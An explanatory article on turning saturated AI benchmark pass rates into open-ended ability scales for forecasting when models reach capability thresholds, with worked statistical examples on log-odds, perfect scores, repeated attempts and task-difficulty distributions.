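# Turning Saturating Benchmark Pass Rates into Open-Ended Ability Scales for Forecasting

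## Why pass rates flatten and what an ability scale is for

Developers and outside testers find out what an AI model can do by giving it tasks. A fixed set of tasks is a suite, usually called a benchmark if it is published, and each task or question in it is an item. Some suites are exams with an answer key. In others, the model gets a computer and a goal, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and a program checks whether it succeeded. The result for an item is usually either right or wrong. The pass rate is the share of items, or of attempts at them, that the model gets right.

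For years forecasters could follow AI progress by plotting benchmark pass rates against dates. This has become difficult because the best models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, and a pass rate near 100 percent can barely rise even if models keep improving. Forecasters therefore convert pass rates into ability scales, which have no upper limit, and place each model on the scale by its inferred ability. They then draw a line through the past models and extend it. An unsound conversion can make the forecast wrong, which matters most when the forecast concerns a dangerous capability such as autonomous hacking or the automation of AI research.

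### How a suite runs out

A pass rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for the September 2026 model of that name, reports two results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The model solved 88.0 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each and 99.2 percent with four. Both pass rates are valid, but scores over time are comparable only if testers keep conditions such as the number of attempts the same.

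Even under fixed conditions, the pass rate must eventually flatten because each item can add to the score only once. The rate stays near the bottom of its range while most items are too hard, climbs as models solve the bulk of the suite, and slows when few unsolved items remain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, a gain of 42.5 points in about three years. Two years later, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent, only 3.8 points higher. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores stop at roughly 93 percent. A shortage of answerable questions would produce the slowdown after 2023 at almost any speed of progress.

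A benchmark suite is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a suite of difficult science questions, is now saturated. The six models that OpenAI listed in September 2026 scored between 92.6 and 96.0 percent on it. Five of them also have scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a harder suite, ranging from 21.4 to 64.6 percent. The two suites test slightly different skills, so the comparison is loose, but there are still large differences between these models that GPQA Diamond can no longer measure.

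*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a suite saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the suite seems to allow. If the top models cluster at 30 percent, the suite has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. The paper's index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are tied and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its standard error. Of 60 widely used language suites, 29 reached 0.7 or more.

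That count is less certain than it looks, because the index registers bunched scores at any level and so also picks up stagnation below the ceiling. "Around half" is also a fair summary only under the researchers' adjustment for suite size. To stop very large suites from dominating, they treated a suite of n items as if it had only √n (10,000 items count as 100), which makes the standard errors larger. With the ordinary formula, most suites moved to another band of the index, usually a neighbouring one, although their order stayed much the same.

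There is less dispute about how quickly benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, puts the usual time at one to three years. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a faster pace, with tests meant to stay hard for years now saturating within months.

### What a forecaster loses

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Developers write these thresholds into their safety frameworks. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, crossing a threshold triggers more scrutiny, more safeguards or both.

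A developer may have little warning that a model is about to reach a dangerous level of ability, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. Its framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the preceding few days, it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so, and had delayed parts of its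 development and release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A useful forecast would have estimated the date of this crossing months earlier, while there was time to build the controls.

Pass rates on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, could not have supplied the date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. The benchmark separates those two models but cannot separate Astra from anything better, so a curve that levels off at 100 percent is compatible with any later ability. The flaws in ExploitBench were also public, and the models might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0 percent on these and Sol 5.5 percent, so this similar test still had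 most of its range unused.

Sometimes pass rates show no trend to extrapolate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Because Zero Energy is one task attempted many times, its pass rate went from 0 to 100 percent between one model and the next, and earlier pass rates gave no sign of the jump.

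*FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, notes that a saturated suite can still be used to confirm that a model has reached a given level, catch regressions and compare smaller models. But such a suite measures ability poorly at the upper end, where thresholds lie.

### Equal steps in score, unequal steps in ability

Well before a pass rate reaches 100 percent, equal gains in it can reflect unequal gains in ability. Imagine 100 high-jump bars set at different heights, and an athlete who clears every bar up to her limit. Suppose the bars are crowded in the middle and sparse near the top, so that going from 50 bars cleared to 60 means jumping two centimetres higher, while going from 89 to 99 means jumping thirty centimetres higher. Both steps add ten points to her pass rate, but the second requires fifteen times the improvement. If the bars were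 crowded at the top instead, the first step would require more improvement, and if they were evenly spaced, the two steps would be equal.

Pass rates alone are not enough to determine a suite's difficulty distribution, meaning how its items are spread from easy to hard. No instrument measures an item's difficulty for an AI model the way a tape measure measures height, and the various ability scales are in effect different substitutes for one.

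The table below shows this effect in real scores, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several hacking suites. The FrontierCyber figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14 | 63 | 49 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17 | 39 | 22 |
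| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3 | 42.4 | 12.1 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1 | 85.4 | 6.3 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5 | 100.0 | 21.5 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5 | 39.0 | 33.5 |

The same improvement appears as anything from 0 to 49 points. Some of that variation must come from the suites testing different skills, but the four FrontierCyber rows cover the whole range and belong to a single suite. In those rows, GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the challenges labelled Hard than on those labelled Easy. The differences are small and may be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that human labels rank items by how difficult they are for a model.

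### Three families of scale

The simplest remedy is to apply a transform, a function that converts a single pass rate into a position on an ability scale. The usual choice is the log-odds, or logit, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the pass rate. It places 50 percent at 0 and spreads out scores near either end, so the distance from 89 to 99 percent is much larger than the distance from 50 to 60. The logit is popular because it requires only the published score. But it stretches scores the same way for every suite, regardless of how widely the items vary in difficulty, and it maps a perfect score, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, to infinity.

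A second approach uses more of the data. When many models have attempted many items, item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, can estimate abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An item that only the strongest models solve is probably hard, and a model that solves such items is probably able. The same reasoning works with whole benchmarks in place of items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics suite, though GPT-2 is much more capable. Two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy suite such as WinoGrande. No single suite covers the whole range of ability, but suites that have been run on some of the same models can be linked on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities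 Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite scale, is built on this principle. It assumes that one number can represent a model's ability across very different kinds of work.

The remaining family of methods uses human time as its unit. Testers record how long a skilled person takes to complete each task, then estimate how long the tasks are that a model can complete. This length is the model's time horizon, a measure that the research non-profit METR made well known for software work. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A minister or a security chief can understand minutes much more easily than logits. But human time may not track difficulty for a model, and AISI concedes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily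 complete others that people find hard.

These scales have no maximum score, but they still depend on suites of limited difficulty, and changing the scale does not add harder tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. By May 2026, two models had solved nearly all of those six, even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each task. When AISI lifted the limit, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

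### Ranking and measuring

An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they tell you who won but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, as with temperature, where the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as between 20 and 30. An ordinal scale is enough for choosing the better of two models, but extrapolation needs an interval scale, for reasons we can illustrate with a few invented numbers.

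Suppose that the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, and that the capability threshold is 8. The trend is a straight line that reaches the threshold four years after the last model. Squaring every number puts the models at 1, 4, 9 and 16 and the threshold at 64. The ranking is the same, but the points now curve upwards, and a forecaster who extends the latest yearly gain of 7 reaches the threshold after almost seven years. If the scale only ranks models, neither version is more correct than the other, so the forecast date depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

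Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves a straight trend straight and the forecast date unchanged, just as a steady warming trend is steady in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues had to fix the zero and unit of their scale by convention, and chose WinoGrande as the reference for both. GPT-5 scores about 2.6 on their scale and about 150 on Epoch's published index, but a forecast should be the same on either. Stretching some parts of a scale more than others, however, can change the forecast. Each family of scales relies on a different assumption, which may be wrong, to treat its steps as equal: log-odds relies on the suite's difficulty distribution, IRT on its account of how success depends on ability, and a time horizon on the idea that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is the same size of step for a model.

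Whether a straight line on a chart of ability over time is evidence about the future depends on why it is straight. Ability may have grown steadily in a unit that will keep the same meaning. But the analyst may also have chosen the transform that straightened the line, or there may be too few models to show a bend. Forecasting from raw pass rates requires assumptions too, because a curve fitted to them needs a ceiling and a shape.

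AISI's own estimates show how quickly a fitted trend can become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

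## Converting one suite's pass rate to log-odds

Suppose four models, released six months apart, each get one attempt at every task in a suite of 50 hacking tasks, none of them broken. They solve 30, 38, 44 and 48 tasks, or 60, 76, 88 and 96 percent. Measured in percentage points, the gains shrink from 16 to 12 to 8, and progress seems to be slowing.

### From counts to a slope

The odds of success are the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones, which is 30/20 = 1.5 for the first model and 48/2 = 24 for the fourth. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. Other functions also convert a bounded score into an unbounded one, and Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the score being bounded is not enough to determine which function is correct.

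| Model | Solved of 50 | Odds | Log-odds | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 12.0 |
| Second | 38 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| Third | 44 | 7.3 | 1.99 | 0.44 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 48 | 24.0 | 3.18 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

The steps between models are 0.75, 0.84 and 1.19 in log-odds, so the four scores that seemed to show a slowdown now seem to show an acceleration. Whether they do depends on how precisely the suite measures each model.

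A standard error expresses that precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a suite's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, so the standard error is the typical amount by which the score would change with a different draw. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 6.9 percentage points for the first model and 2.8 for the fourth. But the logit stretches small differences in p by a factor of 1/(p(1−p)), which is roughly 4 at 60 percent and 26 at 96 percent. Multiplying this factor by the standard error of the pass rate gives the standard error in log-odds, 1/√(n·p·(1−p)), which is largest for the fourth model. The last step of 1.19 has a standard error of 0.84, so it is no evidence of acceleration.

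The next step is to fit a straight line of log-odds against release date, weighting each point by one over its squared standard error, which equals n·p·(1−p). The line rises by 0.86 every six months, with a standard error of 0.20, so the odds of success multiply by e^0.86, or about 2.4, in that time (95 percent interval 1.6 to 3.5). The calculation treats the four scores as independent, although all four models were tested on the same tasks. If the models tend to fail the same tasks, their errors partly cancel when the models are compared, as Miller shows, so the slope's true standard error is probably somewhat below 0.20.

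The weights matter because a single task can move the fourth point so much. The fourth model's log-odds would be 3.89 if it had solved one more task and 2.75 if it had solved one fewer. Solving one more task would have raised the first model's log-odds by only 0.08. If the fourth model's count rises from 47 to 49 solved tasks, the slope of an unweighted line goes from 0.79 to 1.13, while the slope of the weighted line goes from 0.79 to 0.91.

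### Perfect scores

Suppose the fourth model had solved all 50 tasks. Its odds would be 50 to 0 and its log-odds infinite. The score still rules out low ability, because a model with a true success rate of 94 percent would solve all 50 only about one time in 20. But it sets no upper limit, so any finite value for the fourth model's log-odds must rest partly on an assumption.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Position* that when a model gets everything right, the usual standard error on the percentage scale is zero, which wrongly implies that the score is certain. For small suites, they recommend other intervals, including one that starts by assuming all success rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely. For 50 out of 50, that interval runs from 93.0 to 99.95 percent, or from 2.6 to 7.6 in log-odds. The data largely determine the lower end, but the upper end depends heavily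 on the starting assumption.

A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's counts. A perfect score on 50 tasks becomes 50.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 4.62. In simulations, *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* found that log-odds intervals often missed the true value for proportions close to 1 and that this correction fixed this problem. The correction does not always reduce bias, though, as Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985) found in *The effect of bias, variance-estimation, skewness and kurtosis of the empirical logit* that neither adding half nor subtracting half works in every case. The corrected value also depends on the number of tasks, since a perfect score on 500 tasks would become 6.91.

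Clipping replaces any score beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which builds a capability scale to study how fast AI models lose market share, clips accuracies at 0.5 and 99.5 percent before taking logits, so no score can lie beyond −5.29 or +5.29. On a 50-task suite, this changes only scores of 0 and 50. Solving the fiftieth task then adds 1.40 to the log-odds, twice as much as solving the forty-ninth, and a limit of 99 or 99.9 percent would change that value. The choice of limit matters less in their study than it would in a forecast from one suite, because the study combines many benchmarks and scores the typical model on 17 items. But its statistical model assigns each benchmark a single noise level, so a score at the limit is treated as just as precise as a score of 50 percent on the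 same benchmark.

The third option, logistic regression, assumes that the log-odds follow a straight line over time and finds the line that makes the observed counts most probable. It never takes the logarithm of an observed pass rate. On the original four scores it gives a slope of 0.86, the same as the weighted line. With a perfect fourth score, the slope is 1.04, and the line places the fourth model at log-odds of 3.40, or a pass rate of 96.8 percent. That value is finite because the three earlier models and the assumption of a straight line constrain it, so it is not evidence that the trend is straight.

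The table below shows what each treatment does to the example when the fourth model solves all 50 tasks. Slopes are per six months.

| Treatment | Fourth model's log-odds | Slope of weighted line | Slope of unweighted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add half a success and half a failure | 4.62 | 0.87 | 1.35 |
| Clip at 99 percent | 4.60 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Clip at 99.5 percent | 5.29 | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| Clip at 99.9 percent | 6.91 | 0.82 | 2.03 |
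| Logistic regression on the counts | 3.40 | 1.04 | not applicable |

The slope of an unweighted line depends heavily on how the perfect score is adjusted. The weighted slopes vary less, but for a poor reason. The weight formula treats the adjusted pass rate as if it had been observed, so the last score counts less the closer it is to 100 percent. Moving the clipping limit from 99.5 to 99.9 percent raises the last point but lowers the weighted slope. Donnelly and Verkuilen's *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression* shows in simulations that fitting lines to corrected log-odds generally gives biased estimates when proportions are close to 0 or 1, especially with few observations behind each proportion. Where the counts are available, logistic regression is the better default. Reporting the slope without the perfect score, which here is 0.79, is also useful.

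Logistic regression also breaks down if every earlier model fails every attempt and every later model succeeds on every attempt, because the best-fitting slope is then infinite. AISI's Zero Energy results show this pattern, jumping from 0 to 100 percent between two models. Statisticians handle such cases by adding a mild assumption that very large effects are unlikely. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) propose one that in the simplest case is close to adding half a success and half a failure. They justify it by observing that a typical change in an input rarely shifts the log-odds by as much as 5, which is about the distance from 1 to 50 percent. That is sensible for their examples, which include voting and medical data, but a forecaster is partly trying to find out whether it holds for successive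 AI models.

Even a large dataset may contain little evidence about success rates near the top of the range. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on whether AI answers to text-based work tasks were usable. They fitted a logistic regression to the individual judgments of the best models' answers, with linear terms for release date and the logarithm of task length. Steady growth in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, and they project that models will succeed on most of these tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Yet the predicted success rates for most of the tasks they observed were between 44 and 67 percent. They warn that a curve with a different shape near the top could give substantially different dates, although one alternative they tried produced similar results.

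### Repeated attempts are not extra tasks

Testers often run a model several times on each task because its results vary. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so counting each attempt as a separate task makes the standard error too small. If the fourth model made ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks and succeeded in 480 of the 500, setting n to 500 would give a standard error of 0.23 instead of 0.72. But a model that lacks the skill for a task may fail it ten times, and we learn little from the nine extra failures about how it would do on other tasks.

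The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. With m attempts at each of n tasks, the effective sample size is nm/(1+(m−1)ρ). If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full, and if ρ is 1, ten attempts at a task give no more information than one. More attempts can never make a task count as more than 1/ρ independent observations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to AI models that repeatedly judge the same answer. On one benchmark, ten judgments counted as between one and two independent ones.

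Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated ρ for models answering questions that require reasoning and tool use, with 64 attempts at each question. On GAIA, a suite of such questions, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. If hacking tasks behave similarly, the 500 attempts in the example are equivalent to between 63 and 134 independent tasks, and the standard error is between 0.44 and 0.64. That is lower than with a single attempt per task, but still well above 0.23. One formula in the paper divides by the total number of attempts as if all were independent, which contradicts the paper's later breakdown of the variance. Miller's safer rule is to average the attempts at each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

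Given a fixed budget, running more tasks is therefore better than making more attempts at each task. Mustahsan and colleagues work through an example in which results vary much more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks gave a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 attempts at each of ten tasks.

Tasks that are counted separately can overlap too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five attempts from each of 50 starting points. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from, so successes on different items mostly showed the same ability.

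The same system card reports a real perfect score: Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all ten attempts at each of the 35 security puzzles that Anthropic ran from the public suite Cybench. Adding half a success and half a failure gives log-odds of 6.55 if all 350 attempts count separately and 4.26 if only the 35 tasks do. These results can't establish which value is more accurate, because estimating ρ requires some variation in outcomes and every attempt succeeded. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

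### How much a high score can reveal

A log-odds chart has no ceiling, but it contains no more information than the counts behind it. In the 50-task example, the fourth model's position depends on two unsolved tasks. Measuring that model as precisely as the first model would take about 313 tasks with the same mix of difficulty, because tasks a model is almost certain to solve add little information about its ability. Fifty harder tasks, of which the model solved about 30, would give the same precision. But those tasks would start a new scale, and the forecaster could link it to the old one only by working out how much harder the new tasks are.

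## Matching the transform to the spread of task difficulty

The logit treats every suite alike, but the right transform depends on how a suite's difficulties are spread, especially among its hardest items.

### The pass rate as a running count of difficulties

Suppose a model, like the high jumper in the first section, solves every item up to its ability level and fails every harder one. Let θ (theta) be the model's ability and b an item's difficulty, both on the same scale. Let G(b) be the cumulative distribution of difficulty, meaning the share of items whose difficulty is at most b. The model's pass rate is then p = G(θ), so its ability is θ = G⁻¹(p). The transform that recovers ability from the pass rate is therefore the inverse of the suite's cumulative difficulty distribution.

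Four standard distributions of task difficulty each give a common transform. The table applies these transforms to a suite on which the best pass rate rose from 50 to 90 percent in 12 months, with ability assumed to keep growing at the same rate.

| Difficulty distribution | Transform | Time from 90 to 99 percent | Time from 99 to 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) | 13 months | 13 months |
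| Normal | Probit, Φ⁻¹(p) | 10 months | 7 months |
| Uniform | Straight line, clipped at 0 and 100 percent | 3 months | 8 days |
| Exponential | −ln(1−p) | 17 months | 17 months |

If task difficulties follow a logistic distribution, they form a bell shape with a long tail of hard items. Far up the tail, each equal increase in ability covers about the same fraction of the items still unsolved, so the hardest items can be much harder than the rest. The normal distribution is also bell-shaped, but that fraction keeps growing along its tail, and the last few items are only slightly harder than the ones before them. The probit transform, which inverts the normal distribution, therefore stretches high scores less than the logit does.

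If task difficulties are uniform, items are spread evenly up to a hardest one. Extending a straight line through raw percentages assumes this kind of suite. If difficulties are exponential, most items are near the easiest level, and their density falls by a constant fraction with each step up in difficulty, with no upper limit. The upper tail of this distribution resembles that of the logistic, so the exponential transform, −ln(1−p), differs from the log-odds by at most 0.11 at pass rates above 90 percent. The difference is 0.69 at 50 percent and keeps growing at lower pass rates.

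The distribution of task difficulty can also have a tail heavier than exponential. If the share of items harder than θ shrinks only as a power of θ, the log-odds flatten out as ability rises steadily. Similarly, a model's chance of failing a single problem on all k attempts falls exponentially with k, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the failure rate across a whole suite falls more slowly, as a power of k, if and only if very hard problems are concentrated in a particular way near a zero success rate.

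Scores alone are rarely enough to determine which distribution applies. Ho and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve and a clipped straight line to 1,324 benchmark scores. The logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation and the clipped line 86.8 percent, and they did about equally well in cross-validation. Yet in the table above, the step from 90 to 99 percent takes nearly five times as long under one shape as under the other.

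Curves fitted to scores over time have the same problem near the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a logistic curve levelling off at 92 percent best fits GPQA Diamond, but all six models that OpenAI listed in September 2026 scored above that limit. For HumanEval, a coding suite, the best fit is an asymmetric curve called a Gompertz, with an impossible limit of 104 percent. Even if a curve fitted well, we could infer the difficulty distribution from it only if we already knew how fast ability was growing.

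### When success is a matter of chance

Real models sometimes fail easy items and solve hard ones. To allow for this, let F(θ−b) be the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b. It depends only on the gap between the two, and equals 50 percent when they match. The expected pass rate is then

S(θ) = ∫ F(θ−b) g(b) db.

Here g(b) is the density of items at difficulty b, so g(b) db is the share of the suite in a narrow band of difficulty. The integral multiplies each band's share by the chance of success there and sums the results. For a suite of 50 items, it is the average of 50 success probabilities. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, used the same sum for human examinees and concluded that the relation between score and ability must be curved.

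The right transform is now the inverse of S, which combines the success curve with the difficulty distribution. Log-odds are exact when success is all-or-nothing and difficulties follow a logistic distribution. They are also exact in the opposite case, when the success curve is logistic and every item is equally hard, because the suite then behaves like a single item. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) shows a benchmark close to this second case, with items nearly identical in difficulty.

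Between those extremes, averaging logistic curves with different midpoints does not produce another logistic curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn from their environments over time, derives a smooth logistic curve for a whole benchmark only if the midpoints and speeds of the individual tasks' curves are sufficiently aligned.

A normal distribution of difficulties causes less trouble. *Best Test Design* (Wright and Stone, 1979) gives an approximate rule: multiply the log-odds by √(1 + σ²/2.89), where σ² is the variance of the difficulties, and add the average difficulty. Both adjustments are constant for a given suite, so they change the units but not the forecast date.

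All of this assumes that F has the same shape at every difficulty. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the equal steps come from this assumption rather than from the data, since other success curves can fit benchmark data just as well. If the shape may vary from one benchmark to another, the data determine only the ranking of models. The objection is sound. Matching the transform to the suite does not answer it, but does remove a separate distortion caused by the suite's particular mix of items.

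### Steady growth that looks like acceleration

That distortion can be large even in a well-designed suite. Suppose each item has a logistic success curve, F(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), and the difficulties are spread evenly between −4 and 4. The integral is then S(θ) = ⅛ ln[(1+e^(θ+4))/(1+e^(θ−4))]. Five successive models have abilities of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so progress is steady.

| Ability | Pass rate (%) | Straight line, 8(p−½) | Probit | Log-odds | −ln(1−p) |
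|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 3.31 | 1.36 | 2.36 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 3.87 | 2.15 | 4.13 | 4.14 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 3.98 | 2.84 | 6.09 | 6.09 |

The gains in log-odds are 1.02, 1.34, 1.77 and 1.96. A forecaster using these gains would conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed, while one using the raw percentages would conclude that it had almost stopped. The probit happens to be closest to linear here, although the items are not normally distributed.

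The log-odds rise faster at high ability because no items are still hard for the model. At ability 0, the model solves most of the easy items and has little chance on the hardest, so extra ability mainly affects the items in between. An ability of 8 is far above the difficulty of the hardest item, so the model fails only occasionally. Each further unit of ability then divides the odds of failure on every item by e, about 2.7, so the log-odds rise by almost one unit, compared with 0.48 at ability 0.

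With logistic success curves, the log-odds of the pass rate S rise by exactly 1−ρ per unit of ability, where ρ is the intraclass correlation from the previous section, the share of variation in results that lies between tasks. Let P be a model's chance of success on an item. The slope of S is the average of P(1−P), and the slope of the log-odds is that average divided by S(1−S). The average of P(1−P) is the variance that comes from chance on individual items, and S(1−S) is the total variance of a single result, so their ratio is 1−ρ. In the example, ρ falls from 0.52 at ability 0 to 0.01 at ability 8. If GAIA's items have such curves, its ρ values of 0.30 to 0.77 mean that log-odds there rise by 0.23 to 0.70 per unit. Testers who make repeated attempts can check whether ρ is falling as models improve, which would be a warning that the log-odds will rise faster even if ability keeps growing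 at the same rate.

For evenly spread items, Wright and Stone give a formula that inverts S exactly:

θ = h + w(p−½) + ln[(1−e^(−wp))/(1−e^(−w(1−p)))],

where h is the average difficulty and w is the width of the range. The middle term is the straight line, and the logarithm takes over near 0 and 100 percent. With h = 0 and w = 8, the formula turns the five pass rates back into 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their rule for normal difficulties, applied to the same scores, would put the last model at 10.3.

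On a real 23-item test with roughly evenly spread difficulties, a person with one right answer had an estimated ability of −5.8 when the calculation used every item's difficulty, −6.1 under the even-spread formula and −6.8 under the rule for normal difficulties. The standard error was 1.2, so these differences matter little for one person. They matter more in a trend, because the approximation error always pushes extreme scores outwards and so does not average out.

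The even-spread formula stays fairly accurate when items are somewhat unevenly spaced. Wright and Stone report simulations in which items strayed randomly from even spacing by up to one unit, which biased ability estimates by about 0.1 on a 30-item test. But the simulated test-takers had abilities within one unit of the middle of the test, while a model saturating a suite is far above the middle. A thin upper tail of task difficulty is also a systematic departure from even spacing rather than a random one.

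### Clusters and suites built from failures

Many suites are less regular than either the even spread or the bell. *STEM* (2025) examined six benchmarks and found their difficulties polarised, with no dominant group of medium items. In an extreme case, half the items have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 4. As ability rises from −4 to 8 in steps of 2, the pass rates are 25, 44, 50, 56, 75, 94 and 99 percent. Growth seems to stall near 50 percent and then speed up, even though the steps in ability are equal. Taking the logit does not remove this pattern, since the gains are then 0.86, 0.23, 0.23, 0.86, 1.66 and 1.94.

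An exact inverse of S exists for this suite, but it is very steep around 50 percent, where it magnifies noise. With 50 items and one attempt at each, the standard error of ability is 1.06 in the middle of the gap between the two clusters and 0.40 at the upper cluster. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a designer with a fixed number of questions can measure a narrow range of ability precisely or a wide range roughly. A suite with two clusters measures two narrow ranges well, but a trend line that crosses the gap has little data to support it.

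Designers also choose items with particular models in mind. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that they do not sample at random from all possible questions, and that a small group of hard items accounts for much of the separation between the best models. Some designers keep only the items that current models fail. Under the all-or-nothing rule, this cuts off the difficulty distribution at the ability of the model used for filtering. That model scores zero, so its log-odds are minus infinity and the next model's improvement looks enormous. If the original items had an exponential tail, −ln(1−p) avoids this problem, because removing the easier part of an exponential distribution leaves another exponential distribution with the same spread.

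Chance failures add a second distortion. Suppose the designers start with a large pool of items whose difficulties are spread evenly from −4 to 4, run a model of ability 0 on each item once, and keep only the items it fails. The model could have solved some of these but missed them by chance. If its attempts at an item are independent, it would solve 24 percent of the filtered suite on a second try, so a new model that scores 24 percent may be no better than the old one. The designers can measure this effect by running the filtering model again, and the trend should start from that second score.

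### Why weighting items does not remove the maximum

Some testers try to preserve differences between the highest-scoring models by giving more credit for harder items. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark for false statements by AI models, scales its accuracy score by question difficulty because it generates new questions for each test and some sets are harder than others. Testers can also weight each item by the time a human needs to complete it, so that the score is the share of the suite's total human hours that a model can complete.

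If v(b) is the weight on items of difficulty b, the expected score is ∫ F(θ−b) v(b) g(b) db divided by ∫ v(b) g(b) db. This is the earlier formula with a different difficulty distribution, in which heavily weighted items count as if there were more of them. A model that solves every item still scores 100 percent, and the weighting adds no harder items.

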